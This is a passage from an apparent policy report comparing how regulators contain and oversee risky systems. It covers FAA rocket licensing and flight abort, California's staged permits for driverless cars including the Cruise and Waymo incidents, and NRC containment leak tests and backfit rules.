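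SpaceX led the investigation under FAA supervision. The FAA closed it in September 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions. SpaceX had to redesign parts to prevent leaks and fires, strengthen the launch pad, control design changes more carefully, and further analyse and test safety-critical equipment, including the autonomous safety system. It also needed a modified licence before it could fly again. On the second flight, in November 2023, the autonomous system destroyed the upper stage after another fire.

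The seventh flight, in January 2025, showed a different problem. SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage, which broke up about three minutes later. SpaceX concluded that the safety system had triggered automatically and that the breakup had gone as designed. Debris still fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, where it reportedly damaged a car, and airliners had to divert or wait. Another upper stage broke up on the next flight, in March, and disrupted about 240 airline flights. For the ninth flight, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the zone closed to aircraft, to about 1,600 nautical miles.

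Stopping a failed launch doesn't guarantee containment. Destroying the rocket keeps it from flying on to a city, but the pieces still fall through airspace that other people use.

### Old licences and the cost of changes

Part 450 took effect in March 2021, and operators with licences under four older rules had five years to switch to it. SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Blue Origin's New Shepard were among the rockets that switched by the deadline of 9 March 2026, according to Particle.news' *FAA Finalizes Move to Part 450 for All U.S. Commercial Launches*. On 17 March, the FAA (2026) announced that all licensing now took place under Part 450.

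The FAA had promised that the new rule would save work by letting operators choose how to meet a safety goal and put more missions under one licence. Companies complained that it added work. Much of the trouble comes from changes, because a licence covers the launches described in the operator's application, and a different trajectory or a redesigned part may require a licence modification.

The Vanguard USA (2026) cites FAA figures showing that the agency received 17 applications for new licences and 179 requests for modifications in five years. Six modifications to one licence in a single year took 10,747 hours of staff time, or about 1,790 hours each. Thirteen modifications to another licence took 6,846 hours, or about 530 each.

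At 2,000 working hours a year, the first licence alone kept more than five people busy full time. The office had 165 staff in late 2024. These are only two licences, and the FAA cited them to support cutting paperwork, so they may not be typical. The gap between them suggests the hours needed depend heavily on what the operator wants to change. The figures leave out the time the companies spent.

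When the FAA announced a review of the rule in 2024, it put part of the responsibility on applicants, asking them to submit complete applications, change them less during evaluation, and plan missions better so that they would need fewer modifications. This advice is reasonable for a company with a settled design but less useful to one that redesigns its rocket after every test flight. The FAA also has the most reason to re-examine such a company's rocket.

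### The proposals of October and November 2026

In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to reconsider Part 450. The White House wants the country to be capable of at least 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. In October 2026, the FAA proposed five changes, most of which concern paperwork or repeated analysis. For instance, applicants would describe some of their methods once for the whole safety analysis instead of once for each part.

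One of the five rules covers physical containment. Operators could calculate the hazard area from the rocket's maximum energy instead of doing the full analysis that the FAA now requires, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). This need not reduce safety, because the simpler method could produce a larger hazard area if the operator assumes that all the energy goes into throwing the rocket or its debris as far as possible. The operator would then do less analysis but have to clear more land.

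The FAA published three more proposals on 9 November, which affect the decision to end a flight more directly. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes all three.

Under the first, an operator could switch off flight abort during one phase of flight and switch it on again later. At present, an operator can stop relying on flight abort only if doing so would make no material difference to the risk of a catastrophe for the rest of the flight. Switching it off has some advantages because a safety system can destroy a healthy rocket by mistake. But switching it back on adds another step that could fail, so the operator would have to be sure that it works.

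Another proposal would change how operators check the limit of 0.01 conditional expected casualties. Some applicants thought they had to calculate one figure for aborted flights and another for rockets that stray too far to complete a useful mission. The FAA wants them to calculate a single average of both outcomes for each type of failure in each period of flight.

A launch could pass on average expected casualties but fail if each outcome were judged separately. Suppose that an abort works 95% of the time and leaves 0.002 expected casualties, while the rocket strays in the other 5% of cases and leaves 0.1. The second figure alone is ten times the limit. If the average is weighted by likelihood, it is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0069, which is under the limit. The average is a fair measure of expected harm, but it makes a rare and very bad outcome easier to overlook.

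The last proposal covers spacecraft that fall out of orbit naturally, with nobody steering them. Operators could show that the spacecraft would break into pieces unlikely to injure several people at once, instead of calculating conditional expected casualties. The FAA argues that the debris would spread over a huge, mostly empty area.

The FAA expects the single average to save each operator $1,347 and the breakup option to save about 60 hours of engineering work per application. Both savings are small for a licence whose modifications take more than 10,000 hours a year. The October proposal on safety analysis might save more, but the FAA did not have the data to estimate how much.

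Comments on the November proposals were due by 9 December, and the FAA plans a broader overhaul of the rules in 2027. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says industry comments on the October proposals were generally supportive. *Flying* reports that companies and members of Congress have criticised slow reviews, while others fear that the FAA is becoming too permissive. CNA's *US proposes space launch rule changes in potential boost for SpaceX* says the FAA is also hiring aerospace engineers to speed up approvals. More staff would shorten the wait without lowering the standard of proof.

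### More launches under the same limits

Part of the safety concern is the number of launches, because Part 450 limits the risk of each launch but not the total risk for a year. If every launch carried the maximum permitted risk, 204 launches a year would cause an average of one casualty about every 50 years, and 10,000 would cause one every year. Most launches probably stay well below the maximum. The Transportation Department expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, but Walsh cites an FAA forecast of only 507 by 2036.

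*FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* (Head, 2026) reports that the FAA dropped its yearly limit for aircraft in June 2026. The limit had allowed up to 6,412 aircraft a year to cross the outer part of the zone around a launch or reentry, where the risk is higher than air traffic managers would normally accept. The FAA had chosen that number to be 95% confident that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. No aircraft may enter the most dangerous part of the zone.

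Those figures imply a risk of about one in 10 million for each aircraft that crosses, since 6,412 crossings a year for 80 years is roughly 513,000 crossings, and a one-in-10-million risk on each adds up to about 5%. The same confidence would cover only 40 years if there were twice as many crossings a year, and eight years if there were ten times as many.

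## Driverless cars: California's staged permits and emergency exclusion zones

A rocket flight ends within hours or days, and the FAA can study it before the next one, but a robotaxi company runs its cars among the public day and night and changes their software while they are in service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses such fleets in stages. On 28 April 2026 it adopted new rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the country. The rules opened the state's roads to driverless vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more.

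### Three permits in sequence

The first of California's three permits lets a company test on public roads with a trained safety driver at the wheel. The second lets the company test without the driver, but it may not charge passengers. The third, the deployment permit, lets it sell rides or cars to the public. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing permits, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the deployment permit.

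| Permit | Miles a light vehicle must first drive | Miles a heavy vehicle must first drive |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

Before getting its first permit, a company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Heavy vehicles can drive up to 400,000 of their test miles in each phase outside California. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits have no expiry date.

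### Where the cars may drive

Each company must define its cars' operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, weather and hours in which they are built to drive. To get a deployment permit, it must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves in areas outside that domain. It must also list conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably, such as fog or construction zones, and describe what the cars will do if they meet one.

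Keeping a car inside a city is fairly easy, because the car can compare its position with a map. A construction closure is harder, because it may be a row of cones that workers put out an hour ago. The car has to recognise this boundary with the same sensors and software that it uses to drive. The stricter drone rules require containment to survive any single failure, but California's rules do not.

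A company with a deployment permit needs approval for seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher;
- a new geographic area;
- the removal of a restricted condition;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours.

An application for any of these requires another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. New software is not on the list, so a company could replace the program that drives its cars without a new permit, even though the old one drove the test miles. For cars that other people own, the company must switch off self-driving on public roads until the latest safety and map updates are installed. This makes sense if updates fix faults, but it means cars on the road rarely run the software that passed the test.

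### The safety case

At every stage, the applicant must give the DMV a detailed description of its safety case and the evidence behind it. The safety case must show that the driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The evidence must cover broken parts, cyberattacks and day-to-day operations. It must also cover what engineers call the safety of the intended function, which concerns dangerous behavior when every part works as designed, such as a car seeing cones clearly but driving between them.

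For driverless cars, the company must give concrete details such as the average and longest delays in the connection between a car and its remote staff, and describe how it tested that operations remain safe despite those delays. But the rules set no acceptable failure rate, and the law firm Covington points out that they never define "unreasonable risk". The DMV decides case by case and may bring in outside experts.

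The fee for a deployment application is $3,275. If a review took 530 hours, the average for the rocket licences whose modifications the FAA counted, the fee would come to about $6 an hour. California will have to pay for most of any serious review from other funds.

A company that already has a deployment permit must submit a safety case when it asks for one of the seven changes, but the deployment rules set no other deadline for submitting one. The testing rules require a safety case at each two-year renewal, so a company that keeps testing will have to produce one for its testing permits.

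### What 50,000 miles can prove

Suppose a company's cars complete 50,000 miles without a crash. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that they crash fewer than 6 times per 100,000 miles. Road deaths are much rarer. The table compares what a test without a death would show with the 2013 rate for US drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Test miles without a death | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
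|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,750 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 275 |

A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The lower rows overstate how well testing would detect a dangerous car, because half the miles in each come from tests with a safety driver, who can prevent a crash by taking the wheel. California requires companies to report crashes, hard braking and certain failures during testing, but no set number of them leads to automatic refusal.

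The mileage requirement is better at catching frequent faults than rare ones. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, it has a 99% chance of making at least one in 50,000 miles. Rarer faults will often appear only after deployment, so the permit depends heavily on the safety case and on the state's ability to step in later.

### Recalling a fleet from the street

A company with driverless cars must certify that it continuously monitors their condition and the communication link that carries their location. Since July 2026, companies seeking permits for light driverless vehicles have also had to certify that emergency services can reach someone within 30 seconds, through either a dedicated phone line or a voice device on the car. The person who answers must know what is happening around the car. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an emergency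 official directs, or let the official move it.

Emergency officials can also send an electronic geofencing order, which tells driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records complaints that an earlier draft of the rules went beyond the 2024 state law on such orders. The DMV agreed and changed the text, as its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains.

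The two-minute limit therefore applies only to sending the instruction. The DMV says cars inside the zone must leave and others must stay out, but the rules set no deadline for clearing the zone. At 25 mph, a car can travel 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could enter the zone before the instruction reaches it. An official who has never used the system may also have to wait, because the company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to send orders.

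California accepts the applicant's own certification for most of these abilities. Under the drone rules, such evidence would usually count as low assurance. California could get stronger evidence with little effort by sending a test order to clear a few blocks and timing how long the cars take to leave.

Once the cars are deployed, the company sends the DMV quarterly reports on miles driven, certain system failures, and cars that got stuck in a traffic lane. It also sends the DMV its federal crash reports. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

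The routine reports have no separate category for a car that crosses a boundary without crashing or getting stuck, though the DMV can demand details of such incidents once it hears about them. The rules also don't require companies to report their mileage by road type, a breakdown the DMV would need to calculate how often cars go wrong on freeways.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, misidentified the crash as a side impact, and then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

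Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

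On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a crash. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

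In the Cruise crash, the car's attempt to pull over caused part of the harm. Pulling over is normally sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or cause another crash. California's current rules still require companies to explain how a failing car will stop safely, including by moving out of traffic where practicable. The crash shows why the safety case needs to cover what happens if the car misunderstands why it has stopped.

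The 2026 rules allow the DMV to suspend a permit if a company submits misleading information, and to demand video after a crash. But the required data recorder only has to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before the collision, and the crucial part of the Cruise crash came after the collision.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, said at the launch that collisions are more severe at higher speeds and that construction and police activity can look different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

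A year later, the cars were still driving into construction zones. The table draws on Waymo's June recall filing, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It also draws on *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that summarises the November filings.

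| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on its driverless cars and starts returning them to freeways on 25 June |
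| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo limits where its cars operate, to keep them out of closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a construction zone |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The DMV's order also followed an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway service an imminent hazard because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo voluntarily paused rides on its other freeway routes, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

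An American safety recall can fix a car's software with an update, without bringing the car back to a garage. Because Waymo owns its fleet, it could update all its driverless cars within two weeks in June without having to find or persuade thousands of owners, as fixing older drones requires. The November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

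One of the two concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed. The other concerned police directing traffic. A Waymo car had stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, then driven on and crashed. Waymo had already finished the software update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

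But updating every car quickly does not prove that the update works. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, slow down when it might be in one, and give closures more weight against other hazards. In some of the spring incidents, cars had entered a closed lane because they gave too much priority to avoiding something else. The driving software weighed the closure against other considerations, whereas a rocket's safety system ends the flight when the rocket crosses its limit. A strict rule would be harder to apply to a car, which may sometimes need to cross a line of cones to avoid a crash.

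The same thing may have happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of its cars, which could drive on while a stopped bus still had its red lights flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall update had failed, since most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

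California's order requires Waymo to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. The DMV has not said how many successful encounters would be enough. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which no car enters a closure. It can collect some of them with specialists behind the wheel.

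### What 270 million miles leave out

Waymo has a much stronger record on crashes. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo's researchers set out the method in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported to the federal government with police records of crashes of human-driven cars in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures to account for injury crashes not reported to the police and for Waymo's cars driving more in some parts of a city than in others. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

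This is a reasonable way to compare injury rates, and 270 million miles is more than 5,000 times what California requires in each test phase for a light vehicle. Deaths are harder to judge because, at the human rate used earlier, that distance would produce only about three. The rule of three does not apply, because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The miles also span many versions of the software.

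The figures are of little use for judging the freeway problem. The earlier study covered only city streets, and a count of injury crashes would leave out all 11 closed-lane entries in October and November because none caused a collision or an injury. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unsafe for people repairing a freeway. If the entries continue, a car will probably hit someone eventually, and the DMV did not want to wait for that to happen.

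### Restricting part of a permit

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict part of a permit, so it could act against Waymo without shutting down the whole service. It can limit the number of cars, the areas or types of road they use, their hours, or the weather they drive in. It can also require someone to be in the car.

Keeping cars off freeways removes a particular hazard, while cutting the fleet reduces total exposure even if nobody knows exactly what is wrong. Total exposure can matter even for a company whose cars are getting safer. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, although the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

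The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a deployment permit. It can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning that someone is substantially likely to suffer a severe injury before an investigation is over. A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied, based on the company's data, that the company has fixed the problem.

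A regulator whose only option is to shut down a popular service may hesitate until the evidence is overwhelming. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed. The pedestrian crash followed less than two months later. Halving the fleet made a crash less likely but did not change how each car would react to one, so it was a weak measure against a fault that could appear anywhere.

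The freeway ban fits its problem better, because construction zones are most dangerous at freeway speeds, but it still depends on the same cars being able to handle cones and police on city streets. The DMV could have gone further after the November recalls, because it may immediately suspend the permit for cars under an open federal recall that involves the driving system. At Waymo that meant the entire fleet, but the DMV left the city service running.

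This power resembles an aviation regulator's power to issue airworthiness directives, which can order operators to fix or ground aircraft already in service. But the car company usually designs the remedy, and NHTSA does not have to approve it before the cars return to the road. The California restriction adds a review before the cars can go back on the freeway.

### What the companies object to

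Companies argued that California's definition of a safety case was broader than the one in UL 4600, an industry standard, but the DMV kept its definition. The companies also worried that outside experts might leak their trade secrets, and the DMV promised to hold those experts to confidentiality terms. Covington says that some requirements, such as the voice device, may intrude on the federal government's authority over vehicle design, and that the reporting duties overlap with federal ones.

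The testing required to change a permit may be a bigger problem. The rules require 25,000 more test miles even if a company only wants to run the same cars for longer hours. This makes sense for a move from daytime to night driving, but less for adding an hour in the afternoon. Yet a complete rewrite of the software requires no additional miles. The DMV could make the rules both less burdensome and safer by basing new testing on how much a change could affect the car's driving.

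Truck developers were more positive, since they previously could not operate heavy driverless vehicles in California. Kodiak said the rules gave the industry clarity while keeping oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, threatened to sue.

According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents and described its recalls as "standard steps" in improving its technology. A company that finds and fixes faults will file recalls, and punishing it for each one would encourage it to hide faults. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV acted because the cars had entered closures again after an earlier restriction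 and a supposed fix, so another software update was no longer enough to show that the problem was under control.

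## Nuclear reactors: leak tests and the review of older plants

The boundary around a nuclear reactor is a building, so the owner can test it by shutting the doors, pumping in air and measuring how much leaks out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this test a condition of the operating licence for every water-cooled power reactor. Waymo can find out whether its cars respect closed lanes only by letting them encounter closed lanes while driving.

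The containment building is a thick shell of steel or concrete around the reactor and the pipes that carry its cooling water. If a large pipe broke, much of the water would turn to steam and the pressure inside would rise sharply. The shell has to hold the steam and any radioactive material that escapes from damaged fuel.

The general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations require an essentially leak-tight containment that the owner can test. The NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) sets out the tests. The test pressure is based on the design-basis accident, which is the accident the plant must be designed to withstand. For the containment, that accident is a break in the cooling system.

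### How to weigh the air in a building

For the whole-building test, staff shut down the reactor and raise the air pressure, normally to the peak calculated for the design-basis accident. They let conditions settle for about four hours and then measure the leakage, often over a full day. Nobody can see such a small loss directly, so they calculate the mass of air that remains:

*m* = *PV*/(*RT*)

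Here *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume of the building, *T* the absolute temperature and *R* a constant for air.

Suppose the building holds 200 tonnes of air at the test pressure and may leak 0.1% a day, or 200 kg. Kauffman (2002) gives 0.1% as the typical limit for pressurized-water reactors, the most common American type, and 1% for boiling-water reactors. At room temperature, a 0.3°C error in the measured temperature would change the calculated mass by about 0.1%, the whole day's allowance.

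The rules therefore require a second test to check the first. Staff can open a small leak of known size and see whether the measured loss rises by that amount. The two results must agree to within a quarter of the allowed leakage, which is 50 kg a day in the example.

Local tests then cover the places where something passes through the shell. Staff pressurise the seals, air locks and cable openings one at a time or in groups. They also test the isolation valves, which close during an accident to block the pipes that run through the shell.

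| Test | Must be less than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole building | 75% of the allowed leakage | 150 kg a day |
| All seals, openings and valves combined | 60% of the allowed leakage | 120 kg a day |

The margins leave room for the building to deteriorate before the next test. If an accident kept the pressure at its peak for 30 days, a building that leaked at the full 0.1% a day would lose about 3% of its air. The pressure should fall much sooner as the steam cools.

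The procedure's prohibitions may be its most useful part. Once the inspection before a whole-building test has begun, staff may not repair or adjust anything until the test. They must close the valves in the normal way, without tightening them afterwards, because nobody will have the chance to tighten them before an accident. If a leak stops the building from passing, they can fix it and test again, but they must report the original problem. An applicant who tests in private and submits only the successes would break these rules.

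If the containment building fails two tests in a row, the original version of the rules requires a test at every refuelling, or about every 18 months, until it passes two in a row. Major changes to the containment also require a new test of the affected part, whereas software changes to California's robotaxis do not require a new test. The plant's owner runs the tests and keeps the results on site for NRC inspectors. The owner is therefore assessing itself, but against a numerical limit that it cannot reinterpret.

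### Testing less often

The original rules required three whole-building tests every ten years and local tests of most seals and valves at least every two years. According to Kauffman, the NRC had set these intervals by judgment. In 1995 it added an option that let owners with good results test less often, with only one whole-building test required in ten years.

The analysis behind the change came from *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (Dey and Skobla, 1995), which found that even one test every 20 years would add almost nothing to the public's risk. Plant owners then asked for 15-year intervals, and the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute wrote a guideline for longer intervals (NEI, 2007). The NRC accepted 15 years for plants that meet its conditions. Over 60 years, the new schedule would reduce the number of whole-building tests at a plant from 18 to four.

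The tests are expensive and delay the plant's restart. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, calculated that 15-year intervals add little risk as long as the plant's results stay good and its other protections remain in place. An earlier NRC study concluded that even ten times the permitted leakage would not significantly increase risk. The largest releases would come from a containment that had burst or that someone had left open, and a slightly leaky seal matters little by comparison. This is a good reason to test less often, but it also means the test measures one of the less important ways containment can fail.

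A plant's own results are weak evidence for a longer interval between leak tests. According to a member of the NRC's safety advisory committee, an owner qualified for a ten-year interval partly by passing two tests. A containment that failed three tests out of four would still pass two in a row about 6% of the time. The case for longer intervals therefore depends on the combined record of many plants and on the risk calculations.

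Plants also rely on visual inspections between leak tests. In 2009, an inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found a rust hole through the containment's steel liner. Builders had left a piece of wood in the concrete behind the liner decades earlier.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

According to the foreword to ANSI's *Containment System Leakage Testing Requirements* (2002), the industry's test standard, leak tests reproduce only "some of the conditions" of a design-basis accident. The tests use clean, fairly cool air, whereas in an accident the building might contain hot steam, intense radiation and hydrogen that could explode.

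The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a valve in Unit 2 stuck open and let cooling water drain out of the reactor. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. About ten hours later, hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch, less than half the containment's design pressure.

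The shell held, but some radioactive gas escaped. Pipes had carried contaminated water through the wall into a neighbouring building, which was not designed to contain it. The isolation valves had not closed at the start because only a rise in containment pressure triggered them automatically. The average dose to people nearby was about 1 millirem, less than from a chest X-ray. The NRC later required plants to use more than one kind of signal to trigger isolation.

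A containment building can also pass its leak test and later be left open. Later in 1979, staff at the Palisades plant in Michigan discovered that containment valves had been open for about 18 months. The NRC's study of records from 1965 to 1983 found few events in which containment had been lost. Most reports concerned leakage above a test limit.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan far exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the three operating reactors shut down automatically. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, however, at first about 7% as much as at full power. A tsunami about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the designers had assumed, then flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment.

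Without cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted. Pressure in Unit 1's containment rose to more than one and a half times its design pressure. Hydrogen leaked out, probably through overheated seals, and exploded in the building around the containment. More explosions followed at Units 3 and 4, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

A leak test at the design pressure could not have shown what would happen well above it. Both that pressure and the tsunami height assumed in the design came from the designers' analysis. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated in 2008 that waves could reach 15.7 metres, but had not strengthened the plant by 2011. A leak test can show that a building meets its design, but someone also has to keep checking whether the design is still good enough.

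### Auditing 51 older plants

The NRC's leak-test rules date from February 1973, when many plants were already running or nearly built. The NRC (1975) acknowledged in a letter to the owner of the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin that some of these plants might not fully comply. Many other requirements had also changed.

In 1977, the NRC began the Systematic Evaluation Program to compare older plants with current standards, much as US drug regulators were already doing with older medicines. According to the NRC's *Issue 156 Systematic Evaluation Program Settlement Foundations and Buried Equipment*, the program covered 51 plants, and its first phase identified 137 topics on which the requirements had changed enough to justify another look.

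In *Systematic Evaluation of Operating Reactors*, Case (1977) asked the commissioners to approve the second phase, in which staff would examine individual plants. The aim was to look at each plant as a whole before deciding what to change. This can keep an owner from spending heavily on a minor difference from today's rules while a more serious weakness goes unfixed.

The staff started with 11 plants. According to a briefing for the NRC's commissioners, the oldest had started up around 1960 and seven still had only provisional operating licences. Each plant had 137 topics to consider, which made about 1,500 combinations of plant and topic. According to NRC slides on the program's progress, about 275 of these did not apply and other programs were handling another 250. The staff had issued safety evaluations for about 200 of the roughly 975 that remained.

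Progress was slow partly because the program gave the detailed review to the NRC's staff, and the agency had to find the people to do it. In 1966, the NRC's advisory committee had first called for a review of older reactors every ten years. It wanted the owners to do the analysis and the staff to check it, and it later pointed out that the program had not divided the work this way. Giving the review to the staff did make the findings more independent.

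The staff eventually compared ten plants with the 1975 standards. On 27 of the 137 topics, at least one plant needed corrective action. One of those topics was the risk that foundations and buried equipment might sink unevenly. All ten plants already had operating licences, so the staff had found problems that the original approvals had missed or that the old standards had allowed.

The ten audited plants had to correct what the NRC's staff found. The NRC concluded that the 27 lessons would generally apply to other plants of the same age, but the remaining 41 plants never got the same review. In 1995, 18 years after the program began, the NRC's letter *Final Disposition of the Systematic Evaluation Program Lessons-Learned Issues* asked owners to consider whether the lessons applied to their plants. Its suggestions were not binding, and owners did not have to reply.

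### The backfit rule

An applicant for a reactor licence has to prove that the plant is safe. Once the plant has its licence, the burden largely moves to the regulator. A backfit is the NRC's term for a new demand on a licensed plant's equipment, design or operation. Under the backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, the agency normally has to show that the change would substantially increase safety or security and that the benefit justifies the cost.

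The NRC can skip the cost test to make a plant comply with existing requirements, to ensure adequate protection of the public, or to redefine what adequate protection means. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the NRC weigh costs even when ensuring adequate protection. The NRC reissued the rule the next year without that flaw.

In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants with similar containments to install reliable vents, which release gas on purpose to keep the building from bursting. It classed the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't need to justify their cost.

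The staff also wanted filters on the vents to trap radioactive material. It classed the filters as an extra improvement, so they did have to pass the cost test. The calculated benefits did not cover the cost, so the staff also relied on benefits that were hard to express in dollars. The commissioners declined to order filters in 2013 and dropped work on a possible filter rule in 2015.

The backfit rule protects owners who have spent billions on a design the regulator approved. It also discourages the regulator from demanding expensive changes that would achieve little. But it is hard to put a monetary value on preventing a rare disaster, and the rule makes it easy to leave an old weakness in place when nobody can say how likely it is to cause one.

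### Containment without a containment building

Some new reactors use gas, molten salt or liquid metal as a coolant instead of water. Many run at low pressure and would not fill a building with steam if a pipe broke. In 2018, the NRC accepted that such designs could use functional containment, a set of barriers that together keep radioactive material out of the environment.

TRISO fuel consists of uranium particles, about the size of poppy seeds, coated in layers of carbon and ceramic. Each particle's coating works as a tiny containment. The surrounding fuel material, the cooling system and the reactor building can hold back some of what escapes it.

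A manufacturer can't pressure-test each of a billion fuel particles, so the evidence has to come from sampling and from tests under heat and radiation. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one particle in 100,000 is defective, the manufacturer would have to examine about 300,000 without finding a defect. At that rate, a core with a billion particles could still contain 10,000 defective ones, and the designer would have to show that their combined release is acceptable.

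The calculation for several barriers also depends on whether they fail independently. If three barriers each let through 1% of the radioactive material that reaches them, one part in a million gets out. If the same overheating weakens all three so that each lets through 10%, one part in a thousand gets out, 1,000 times as much. Functional containment can be as good as a containment building, or better, but its owner can't demonstrate that with one measurement.

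### The 2026 revision

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. These are the main reactor rules that bear on containment and older plants:

| Rule | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Commissioners affirmed the final rule in March 2026 | Optional licensing route based on risk assessment |
| Demonstration data | Final in October 2026 | Applicants can reuse evidence from federal test reactors |
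| Part 57 | Proposed; comments closed in June 2026 | Faster licensing for very small reactors |
| Reactor licensing revision | Proposed in July 2026 | More alternatives to fixed design rules; longer renewals |
| Rules for existing plants | Proposed in September 2026 | Changes how the NRC sets new requirements |

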